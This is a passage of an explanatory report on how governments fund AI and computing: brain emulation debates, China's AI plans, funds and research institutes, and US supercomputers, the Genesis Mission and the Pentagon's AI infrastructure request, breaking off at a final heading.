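Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg were less worried about spillover. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, they argued that emulation need not depend on understanding the brain's algorithms and may not help AI research much. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues instead that anyone who has solved between 5 and 95 percent of the problem can already extract useful capabilities from the brain but cannot yet reproduce a human being. Researchers would probably use machine learning to fill the gaps in their data, which would make the result more capable and less human. The essay acknowledges that mapping connections alone might be harmless.

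So far, events have not fully supported either side. Powerful and poorly understood AI did arrive before emulation, as Bostrom and the workshop had feared, but it grew out of deep learning on huge amounts of text and other data. Little in frontier models can be traced to Blue Brain, the HBP or MICrONS, while AI has made brain maps much cheaper. Koene and Sandberg's view therefore looks more accurate for the work that states have funded. The essay's warning is harder to test, since its author could reply that the field hasn't yet reached 5 percent.

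One fly model does show the mixture the essay describes. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network from the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and used machine learning to set the unknown properties of its neurons, training it to detect movement in films. The network developed many of the responses biologists had measured in real flies. This made it valuable for studying flies, but ordinary AI could already detect movement in video.

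Brain emulation may arrive too late to provide a safer route to general AI. Saad (2025) calls progress towards detailed human emulations modest compared with deep learning, and says they may not be feasible for decades. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records that researchers met in Oxford in May 2023 to reconsider whether they could speed up the work. A crash programme would have to solve interpretation as well as scanning, and nobody knows how to use funding to achieve that quickly.

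Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) thought brain emulation would be safer if it came early, while computers were slow, because the first emulations would then be few and slow, and society could adjust. That argument has weakened as hardware has moved ahead of brain data. If a complete human brain scan and a way to interpret it became available now, a large company could soon run many copies of the emulation, possibly faster than a living brain.

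They also tentatively favoured open research if computers could be made secure. They warned that if attackers could always break in, openness might make matters worse, because a thief could steal a copy of a person and run it. In August 2026 IARPA asked for automatic repairs in response to a flood of software flaws, which suggests that computers aren't yet secure enough. So far, the published brain maps come from animals and small samples of human tissue, and none contains enough information to run as a person.

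## China's state programmes for brain-inspired and general AI

Europe and the United States have mostly funded brain research and AI from separate budgets, with a few exceptions such as SyNAPSE and MICrONS. China's government has planned them together since at least 2016. According to Hannas and Chang, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that year's national science plan mentioned AI but left it off the list of major projects, which included "brain science and brain-inspired research" instead. Hannas and Chang note in *China AI Brain Research* that all AI is inspired by the brain in the most basic sense, so a "brain-inspired" project may involve anything from spiking chips to ordinary neural networks.

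### The plan of 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives targets for the core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $140 billion) by 2030. These targets are for the size of the industry, much of it private, and not for public spending. The plan sets no overall budget and calls for funding "guided by the financial administration and dominated by the market".

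The plan's research topics include brain-inspired learning and memory, energy-saving brain-like chips, and systems in which people and machines think together at or above human level. Whether general AI was also a goal depends on how one translates *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence". CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* reads the plan as naming general AI as a key to dominating the field. DigiChina's translators rendered the phrase as "common AI", in a list of theories to study. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab also thinks the 2017 wording can safely be read as general-purpose AI (in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*). That reading seems better, because a government that considered general AI the key to the field would probably have given it more than a place in a list.

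The State Council justified the plan partly by noting that other developed countries were making their own AI strategies. This is some evidence that China was reacting to rivals, but it has the same weakness as DARPA's talk of Japan in the 1980s.

### Funds, vouchers and computing centres

Much of the state's money reaches companies as equity, often through guidance funds. A government body puts up part of a fund's capital, and a manager raises the rest and chooses the companies. In Shanghai's latest round, the city's three big industry funds invited managers to apply in July 2025, and 53 organisations did. In January 2026 the city announced 17 winners, six of them for AI. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026), the city funds plan to put in 4.71 billion yuan, about a fifth of the 22.89 billion yuan that the 17 new funds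 should reach in total. Some of the rest may also be state money, because state-owned banks and companies invest in such funds.

The central government has larger funds. In May 2024 it set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). The finance ministry has the biggest stake, and the other investors include state banks and firms linked to local governments, according to Fortune (2024). A national AI fund followed in January 2025. Ma and Tan (2025), in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*, say the industry and finance ministries created it jointly. But its 60 billion yuan comes from the chip fund, its only limited partner, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the technology site TMTPost. Adding the two funds together would therefore count that 60 billion yuan twice.

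| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion yuan | Target size of China's core AI industry in 2030 |
| 344 billion yuan | Capital of the third chip fund (2024) |
| 100 billion yuan | Target size of the city of Beijing's robot industry in 2027 |
| 60 billion yuan | Capital of the national AI fund (2025), part of the 344 billion |
| 22.9 billion yuan | Planned size of the 17 Shanghai funds (2026), for AI, chips and medicine |
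| 0.87 billion yuan | Budget for the first call of the science ministry's AI programme (2018) |

None of these figures measures actual spending. The Standard's *China unveils AI driven investment firm* describes the 60 billion yuan as registered capital, which a fund invests gradually. Only the last row is a conventional research budget, and it is far smaller than the others. Bank of America forecast that China would invest up to 700 billion yuan in AI equipment and buildings in 2025, including 400 billion from government, but this is less reliable than published accounts would be.

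State investors partly replaced foreign ones. Deals with foreign investors made up 54.8 percent of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018, but about 20 percent in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. She attributes the fall to tension with the United States, including President Biden's 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese AI and chips. Meanwhile, state-linked investors went from fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 to more than 140 in 2025, according to counts by the data company PitchBook, reported by *Fortune* and cited in *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (JawaPos, 2026). *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, July 2026) ranks the state first among the country's technology investors.

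Some of this money will be lost. Wang writes that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in two years. Some Chinese investors see this as a sign of a bubble, but Wang thinks it more likely reflects industrial policy, with money arriving faster than the AI industry can absorb it. The government has used state capital to build priority industries before, including solar panels and electric cars. The earlier chip funds also had successes, along with failed projects and corruption scandals.

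Cities also subsidise compute, often with vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for renting processors. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers in July 2025. Other cities build computing centres. The one in Wuhan opened in 2021 with 100 petaflops, grew to 400 by September 2024 and reportedly served 300 companies (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025, *Wuhan’s AI Development*). A petaflop is 10^15 FLOP a second. If the figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic that AI centres usually quote, the centre is equivalent to about 400 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which is enough to help local firms but far too little to train a frontier model. All of Wuhan's centres together were due to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, equivalent to about 30,000 H100s, though a company could not easily use them as one machine.

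Military-civil fusion is the policy of sharing research, equipment and people between the armed forces and civilian institutions. The 2017 plan called for AI to move between the two in both directions, and listed command decisions, war-gaming and weapons among its military uses. China publishes no total for military AI spending, and the policy makes that spending harder to count because one facility can serve both sides. Wuhan's supercomputing centre, for example, supports gene sequencing, aerospace and national defence.

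### The China Brain Project

Chinese scientists proposed a national brain project in 2016, and the government launched it in 2021 with a reported budget of 5 billion yuan (about $750 million). The first call for proposals offered about 3.1 billion yuan. The project's designers describe it as one body with two wings. The body is research on how the brain produces thought, and the wings are research on brain disease and brain-inspired computing.

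The project's most distinctive strength is its access to monkeys, which are far closer to people than mice are. In 2023 Chinese researchers published a map of the macaque cortex that shows where each of 264 cell types lies. Unlike the MICrONS map, it doesn't show which neurons connect, so it would provide only some of the data an emulation needs.

Mu-ming Poo, the project's best-known scientist, doesn't expect brain research to replace language models. He thinks a language model can serve as a robot's brain, and that humanoid robotics will be the most active field of the next five to ten years.

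### Two Beijing institutes

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in 2018 with support from the city and the science ministry. Huang Tiejun, its founder, names three paths to general AI: large models, robots or other agents that learn by acting in an environment, and brain emulation. BAAI has published work on all three. In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, only a small part of which were used for each input. In 2024 BAAI and its partners published a roundworm model with 136 detailed neurons, a simulated body and a simulated environment, which zigzagged towards food as real worms do. BAAI releases many of its models openly. The United States put BAAI on a trade blacklist in March 2025.

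The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) was set up in 2020 under Zhu Songchun, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. Zhu thinks training on huge amounts of text is the wrong approach. Under the slogan "small data, big tasks", he argues that an agent should have its own values and goals and learn as a child does. In 2024 BIGAI presented Tong Tong, a virtual girl who, it claimed, behaved like a three- or four-year-old. It has also published a proposal for testing general AI in simulated homes and social situations.

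Zhu's group and Peking University are building a "large-scale social simulator" in Wuhan. A BIGAI researcher describes it as a virtual society of millions of people, in which officials could try out a decision and watch its long-term effects. Zhu has said it could help manage big cities, including by monitoring people's movements. Hannas and colleagues at CSET believe it is also meant to make the AI itself more general, through constant contact with human activity. The simulator has clear uses in surveillance and planning, but whether it would lead to general AI is much less certain, and no published test is known to show that it does.

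Zhu and Wu Zhiqiang, who manages the Wuhan institute, both received many grants from US defence-related agencies while they worked in the United States. The expertise those grants funded ended up with a rival state, though no secret results were involved.

### Darwin and other brain-like machines

Zhejiang University, in Hangzhou, has been building spiking hardware since 2015, when its first Darwin chip had 2,048 neurons. Its computers have grown quickly:

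- Darwin Mouse (2020) had 792 second-generation chips and 120 million neurons, and used 350 to 500 watts.
- Darwin Monkey (2025) has 960 third-generation chips, more than 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses, and uses about 2,000 watts.

Darwin Monkey has more neurons than Intel's Hala Point but slightly fewer synapses. It has about 50 synapses per neuron, compared with TrueNorth's 256 and the thousands in a real brain. Reaching the human brain's 10^14 synapses would take about 1,000 of these machines and 2 megawatts, roughly the same as with Hala Point. The name refers to the machine's approximate number of neurons (a macaque's brain has around 6 billion), not to its abilities.

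The third-generation chip can change its synapses as it runs, which TrueNorth could not do. The university reported that Darwin Monkey had run a brain-like version of a DeepSeek model to solve mathematical problems and write text. The demonstration suggests that the machine has practical uses, but it didn't settle the important question of whether it did this work more efficiently than a graphics processor.

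A different group has tried to put spikes into language models. In September 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation released SpikingBrain, two models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The researchers converted an existing open model, so they needed less than 2 percent of the usual training data. Given a text of four million tokens, the smaller model began to answer more than 100 times sooner than a comparable standard model. Most of this gain came from a method that uses less computation to relate the words in a long text to each other, and little came from the spikes. The spikes should save energy on suitable hardware, but the team trained and ran the models on Chinese graphics processors.

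### The supercomputers that left the rankings

The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by their speed on a standard calculation. Entry is voluntary. China's Sunway TaihuLight led the list from June 2016 until June 2018, but China then stopped submitting its newest top machines.

In 2021 specialists reported that China had two computers able to perform more than 10^18 calculations a second, at least a year before the first American machine officially reached that speed. They were Tianhe-3 and a successor to TaihuLight that outsiders call OceanLight. The evidence for OceanLight is strong, and more is known about it than about Tianhe-3, because scientists published work they had done on it. In one paper, which won a major prize in 2021, they used nearly 42 million processor cores to simulate a quantum computer. Readers could estimate the machine's size and design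 from such details.

The usual explanation for the silence is fear of sanctions. The United States restricted exports to four Chinese supercomputing organisations in 2015 and seven more in 2021, citing work on weapons. A high place on the list would draw more attention to a machine and its suppliers. But the secrecy was selective. In November 2024 Wuhan's supercomputing centre still appeared near the top of Graph 500, a less famous ranking of supercomputers by their performance on data-heavy problems.

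The hidden supercomputers probably matter more for weapons and science than for frontier AI models, which companies with large clusters of AI chips can train much faster. In 2022, researchers from Tsinghua University, BAAI and other institutions described BaGuaLu, software that trained a model with 14.5 trillion parameters on the new Sunway machine at more than 10^18 FLOP a second. They said it could handle 174 trillion parameters, which they compared to the number of synapses in a human brain. They were testing speed and size, and did not train the models long enough to make them capable. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the speed the researchers reported, the Sunway machine would have needed about eight months to do that, running nothing else.

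### Racing to general AI, or spreading AI through the economy?

CSET's analysts make the clearest case that China is racing to build general AI. In the Wuhan study, Hannas and colleagues write that China and the United States are both in this race, and that China's national government shares the goal. They define general AI as AI that matches or exceeds human skill at most cognitive operations. Hannas used to oversee the CIA's work on open sources about Chinese science, according to The Washington Times (2025). He therefore knows the Chinese literature unusually well, but he also comes from an agency whose job was to look for threats.

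Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) disagree. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that this story was created almost entirely by US-linked actors. Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different goals. Many Chinese institutes say they want human-level AI, but few claim to be pursuing the runaway superintelligence that worries Rendall and his colleagues.

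Official texts have moved towards general AI since 2017, though not far. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Qian notes that the plan lists this separately from general-purpose models, so the old ambiguity between the two has gone. But general AI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary, and "explore" is a mild verb for a national goal. Most official instructions are about using AI. The State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science, consumption and government, and the government's work report for 2026 calls for large-scale commercial use in key sectors, according to CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster.

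Robots are harder to classify, because putting them to work in factories fits a mainly economic aim as well as a pursuit of general AI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen official steps from 2023 to 2025 to promote "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the world. The city of Beijing planned to put 10,000 such robots to work by 2027. A national standards body published a scale for grading embodied systems whose highest grade is general AI. Hannas and colleagues conclude that China is pursuing economic growth and general AI together. MERICS's *Embodied AI* emphasises Xi Jinping's belief in technology as an answer to economic and social problems. Qian suspects that officials mostly want to make up for a shrinking workforce, while scientists describe their own interest in general AI in terms that officials like.

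The scientists have access to the leadership. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, who regards general AI as machines that can perceive, act and adapt in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi. Qian also warns against judging by words alone. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai had already reported an AI system that found over 100 new network designs in two days. The Chinese laboratories presented this work as better agents and wider adoption, though people in Silicon Valley would call it a step towards AI that improves itself.

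### Who paid for the leading laboratories

DeepSeek, which most openly pursues general AI, grew without state investment. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it from his hedge-fund business, and it took no outside capital until 2026, according to Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada que deve avaliar DeepSeek* (2026). By then its R1 model, released in January 2025, had caused American technology shares to fall.

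In May 2026 the national chip fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first funding round. A month later, The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026) named the national AI fund as the likely investor. Since the chip fund supplies the AI fund's capital, both reports may concern the same money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, led the round himself and repeatedly told investors he was still committed to general AI, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion, according to *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026). In October it raised nearly $16 billion more from investors including some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

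The second round was almost twice the size of the entire national AI fund, so that fund alone could not have paid for a laboratory like DeepSeek. State investors arrived after DeepSeek had proved itself, so they may speed up its future work but did not help produce R1.

Other laboratories received public money earlier. Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University, got 1 billion yuan from state investors in Hangzhou in March 2025 and smaller sums from Zhuhai and Chengdu. Moonshot AI and StepFun have both state and private backers. Cities often invest to attract jobs and a future stock-market listing, so a city's stake in a laboratory that aims to build general AI doesn't show that the city shares that goal.

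### Controls on people, chips and capital

Early in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States. In April 2026 they reportedly began requiring strategic AI companies to get approval before accepting American investment. They also reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that by October Manus had split from Meta and was raising $500 million.

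These measures show that the Chinese government considers AI expertise a strategic asset. They partly mirror American measures and, together with the retreat of foreign investors, are the best evidence in this case that each government is reacting to the other. But a country that only wanted a strong AI industry would also guard its experts.

Decisions about chips are more revealing. During 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips and told state-funded data centres to use domestic ones. A government that wanted general AI as soon as possible would presumably let its laboratories buy the best chips. China accepted slower progress in the short term to build up its own chipmakers. This fits a long effort to become self-sufficient much better than a sprint, although a country that expected the contest to last for decades might make the same choice.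 In December 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 in China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington wasn't consistently racing either.

A shortage of chips may also affect what Chinese researchers believe about general AI. China is at a disadvantage if general AI depends mainly on compute, but its factories are an advantage if general AI depends on robots and data from the physical world. Qian thinks the interest in embodied AI comes partly from this incentive and partly from sincere belief in the approach. She adds that it suits American companies just as well to believe that general AI depends on compute, because they have plenty of chips.

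## State supercomputers, the Genesis Mission and the AI Arsenal

For decades American state supercomputers, like China's hidden ones, mattered more for weapons and science than for AI. The US government was the leading buyer of the fastest computers because it had to break codes and design nuclear weapons, which no company did. AI companies have since overtaken it. In 2026 the Trump administration asked for tens of billions of dollars to catch up, but by late November Congress had not approved most of the money.

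### Codes and bombs

After the Second World War, engineers who had worked on code-breaking machines for the US Navy founded a company in Minnesota called Engineering Research Associates. In 1950 they delivered a computer called Atlas to the agency that soon became the NSA, and a year later they offered a commercial version. One of the company's young engineers, Seymour Cray, later designed the fastest computers of the 1960s and 1970s.

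Code-breakers needed to test huge numbers of possible keys and search intercepted messages for patterns. Weapons designers needed to simulate explosions, which they did by dividing the material into small cells and calculating how each one heated, moved and pressed on its neighbours over many short time steps. The army had paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables, but its first large job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

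In 1956 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory ordered a computer called Stretch from IBM, and the NSA paid for an extended version. IBM lost money on Stretch but reused much of the technology in its commercial computers. Seymour Cray's company delivered its first machine to Los Alamos in 1976.

The weapons laboratories needed even more computing power after the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, because they now had to use simulations to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia in 1996, was the first computer to perform a trillion FLOP a second. It divided the work among thousands of ordinary Pentium Pro processors. Its design descended from a prototype that DARPA had helped pay for through Strategic Computing, whose work on parallel computing continued after hopes that it would produce machine intelligence had faded.

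### Did the state pay for the graphics processor?

Video game players paid for most of the graphics chip's development, but state money helped turn it into a general-purpose computer. In the early 2000s Ian Buck and others at Stanford wrote Brook, a programming language for doing non-graphics calculations on graphics chips, and DARPA was one of their sponsors. Nvidia hired Buck and in 2006 introduced CUDA, the software that most AI researchers came to use.

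DARPA and the Energy Department then paid chip companies directly to develop processors for future supercomputers. The table gives the announced values of the main awards, not what the agencies eventually spent.

| Year | Sponsor | Recipient | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DARPA | A team led by Nvidia | $25 million |
| 2012 | Energy Department | AMD | $12.6 million |
| 2012 | Energy Department | Nvidia | $12.4 million |
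| 2012 | DARPA | Nvidia | Up to $20 million |
| 2014 | Energy Department | AMD | More than $32 million |
| 2017 | Energy Department | Six companies, including AMD and Nvidia | $258 million |

By 2012 Nvidia and AMD were each spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development, so these awards were small by comparison. They may still have influenced the designs, since the agencies wanted chips that did far more work per watt, which data centres later needed too. For the 2017 awards, the companies had to cover at least 40 percent of the cost. The awards therefore seem to have drawn in private spending, though the companies may have planned much of the work anyway.

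The Energy Department probably had more influence as a customer. In 2012 its Oak Ridge laboratory installed Titan, with 18,688 Nvidia graphics processors. That year, researchers in Toronto used two gaming cards to train the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom. AMD depended more on the state than Nvidia did. Its graphics processors power Frontier, which in 2022 became the first American machine to officially reach 10^18 FLOP a second, and El Capitan, installed at Lawrence Livermore in 2024. AMD sells a close relative of El Capitan's chip to AI companies.

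### How companies overtook the state

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 machines built for AI or suitable for it. Companies owned about 40 percent of these machines' computing power in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell below 20 percent. These shares are approximate, because the dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and both companies and governments hide some of their machines. But the change is too large to be explained by which machines the researchers happened to find.

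The fastest public machines grew by a factor of 1.9 each year, while the fastest private ones grew by a factor of 2.7. At those rates, the ratio between them doubles about every two years.

In March 2025 the largest machine in the dataset was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis with 200,000 AI chips at an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. El Capitan cost about $600 million and had 22 percent of Colossus's AI performance. By September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre was Colossus 2, with a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. El Capitan uses about 30 megawatts. The newest AI chips do at least as much work per watt as El Capitan's, so El Capitan's AI performance has probably fallen to around 3 percent of the leading site's.

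### Simulation speed and training speed

El Capitan still led the TOP500 ranking in late 2025, although Colossus was far more powerful for AI. The ranking measures a kind of arithmetic that AI companies rarely need.

A simulation normally uses 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. It may run for millions of steps, each starting from the result of the last, so small rounding errors can build up until the answer is useless. Training a neural network makes many small corrections based on samples of the data. The sampling already makes these corrections noisy, so a little rounding does no harm, and most of the work can use 16-bit numbers, which are accurate to only two or three digits. Shorter numbers also take less memory and need smaller circuits.

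El Capitan has performed 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP a second on the 64-bit TOP500 test. With 16-bit numbers, its 44,544 processors have a combined peak of about 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP a second, 24 times as much. At 40 percent of this peak, which is realistic for a well-run training job, it could repeat GPT-4's training in about two weeks. But the machine is also needed for other work, and newer frontier models take much more compute to train.

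Chip designers have also begun to give up 64-bit performance to make room for AI. Nvidia's B300 performs about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers but only about 1.3 × 10^12 with 64-bit ones. Fewer than 20,000 B300s would match El Capitan at AI training, but matching its TOP500 result would take about 1.4 million, unless software emulated 64-bit arithmetic. A government that needs both weapons simulations and AI therefore can't simply buy the same chips as AI companies.

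### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. He put the Energy Department in charge and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The aim is to use AI to double the productivity of American research and development within a decade. The director is Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM.

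The order called for an American Science and Security Platform. According to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), this will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. POWER's *The Genesis Mission* reports that Gil expects conventional supercomputers to run precise simulations and AI machines to learn from the results. He expects quantum computers to take on some problems later, and AI agents to carry out long sequences of research tasks using all of these machines.

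Fusion research shows why the combination is useful. A detailed simulation of the hot plasma in a reactor can take days or months. Researchers can run it many times, then train a neural network on the results to predict the simulation's output. Gil says such "surrogate models" produce answers thousands to tens of thousands of times faster, so engineers can try many more designs. However, the network may be wrong about a design unlike any in its training data. In a similar project, Brookhaven National Laboratory is building a model meant to calculate flows in the electricity grid 100 times faster.

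In February 2026 the Energy Department published 26 challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, critical minerals and quantum computing. In July the White House announced a broader set involving other agencies. It includes finding the causes of chronic disease, detecting biological threats and designing weapons faster, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026).

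The Department of Energy chose 278 projects in July and had 297 by October. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes twelve of the later ones, which are larger "Phase II" awards worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each on average. One team will build a digital copy of an experimental fusion device, another will design chips that survive in space, and a third will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that AI models can train on it. The AI in these projects consists of specialised tools, though the department calls it "Super Intelligence".

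The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Energy Department that maintains the country's warheads, handles the classified part of the mission. It owns El Capitan, and its three weapons laboratories have also had access to an OpenAI model on a Los Alamos supercomputer since 2025. Outsiders can see a list of the university projects but not of the weapons work, so they can't tell how much of the mission's computing goes to weapons.

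### What the $5 billion covers

The best-known figure for Genesis comes from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who in July 2026 announced "more than $5 billion" in federal commitments. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* attributes these to around 15 agencies, so the figure is neither the Energy Department's budget for Genesis nor a sum that Congress voted for it. An agency can commit research money it already has or money it hopes to get in later years, and FedScoop gives no breakdown between the two.

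| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $150 million | Appropriation for AI models and scientific data in the budget law of July 2025, before Genesis began |
| $293 million | Call for proposals, March 2026 |
| $159 million | Twelve Phase II awards, October 2026 |
| More than $5 billion | Commitments by around 15 federal agencies |
| $2.5 billion | Commitments by industry partners, including computing and access to models |
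| $1.2 billion | Request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, fiscal year 2027 |
| $467.8 million | Ceiling for Genesis work in the Senate committee's draft, fiscal year 2027 |

The $293 million was the amount on offer in March, as Liu (2026) explains in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. People sometimes mistakenly describe it as money already awarded.

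The companies' $2.5 billion is even harder to interpret. Microsoft's share is $60 million, made up of $40 million in credit for its own cloud and AI services over three years and $20 million in help from engineers and related support. If a company values such credits at its list price, they cost it less than the stated amount. Scientists who use the credits also learn to use the company's products. Still, a laboratory benefits if it would otherwise have to pay for the computing.

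### Access to models, or a state model?

Genesis mainly gives scientists access to companies' models. In February 2026 the department's partners included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD, and Gil was relying on large, company-owned AI machines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). In April he said publicly that there was a gap in the government's own AI computing.

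The laboratories do train models, such as the surrogates for fusion and the grid, which can be very useful without being general. The 2025 budget law also provided $150 million for preparing data and for early work on "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. That work is closer to the concerns about general AI, but the money is far too little to train a frontier model and run the experiments behind it.

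Planned hardware could make it more feasible for the government to train its own model. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors for the Argonne laboratory, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. It would have about five times El Capitan's AI performance. Nvidia said researchers could use it to train large models for open science. But the department has announced no plan to train a general-purpose model that would compete with its partners' models, and it would have little reason to while they provide theirs at a discount.

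Gil justifies the mission partly by citing competition with China. At an event in April he described China's pace as a measure for America's and said the United States lacked "a luxury" of time. He was asking Congress for money, which gave him good reason to say this, just as DARPA had good reason to cite competition with Japan in 1983. The evidence that American officials think this argument helps them win funding is stronger than the evidence that Genesis responds to a particular Chinese programme.

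### The complaint about research money

Genesis grew while the administration was trying to cut funding for other science. For fiscal year 2027 it requested $4.0 billion for the National Science Foundation, 55 percent less than the year before. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that the mission was worthwhile but couldn't replace the foundation, which had funded much of the research that led to modern AI.

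A more specific complaint is that Gil's office has diverted money from the Energy Department's other research. Gil disputed reports of this in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. He has also argued for more total funding, telling FedScoop that a shortage of money was keeping the mission from achieving as much as it should and that Congress was his highest priority.

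His critics have a reasonable concern even if nobody has broken a rule. Congress hasn't passed the 2027 budget, so the department must fit new Genesis projects within 2026 funding levels. A physicist whose existing simulations now count as part of Genesis may lose nothing, but one whose field doesn't fit any of the challenges could find fewer grants to apply for.

Congress has been cautious about the mission. Both chambers rejected the request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office. In November the Senate committee proposed a ceiling of $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices, less than a tenth of the commitments Kratsios had announced. A temporary law kept the department running until 11 December, and legislators had not yet agreed on a final figure.

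### The Pentagon's AI Arsenal

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked for much more. Its *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in fiscal year 2027, nine times DARPA's whole request for the same year.

The department says its commands and agencies have wasted money by buying separate clusters of graphics processors as they needed them. It wants to replace these clusters with shared, mostly government-owned infrastructure. The plan includes a "strategic training core", regional centres near military commands, and computers in shipping containers that troops could take into the field.

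Press reports give three different totals for this plan, and Russia's state news agency found how they fit together. RIA Novosti's *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры* divides the $46 billion as follows:

| Part | Request, fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers and AI chips | $29.5 billion |
| Building and upgrading data centres, including power and cooling | $12.3 billion |
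| Related equipment, such as modular data centres, cables and encryption devices | $4.2 billion |
| Total | $46.0 billion |

American reports support two of the three parts. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* identifies the $29.5 billion as the AI Arsenal initiative. The budget documents it quotes also mention building data centres under that name, so the split between chips and buildings may be less clear than the table suggests. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* lists the $4.2 billion as a procurement budget line called "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". The whole plan has the same name, so this line is easy to mistake for the full request, though it is only about a tenth of it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for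 the Department of War* adds to the confusion by calling the full $46 billion an "AI arsenal".

Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the hardware. At that price, $29.5 billion would buy roughly 840,000 chips, but newer chips cost more, so the real number would be lower. The purchase would still create one of the largest collections of AI chips in the world, and the Pentagon could train a large model on a fraction of it. Most of the uses the Pentagon has described involve running companies' models for planning, logistics and threat analysis. Private orders are even larger. In August 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Nvidia announced plans to deploy two million graphics processors (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*).

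Besides the $46 billion, the same part of the budget includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million for projects in areas such as cyber operations and intelligence reports.

### What Congress decided

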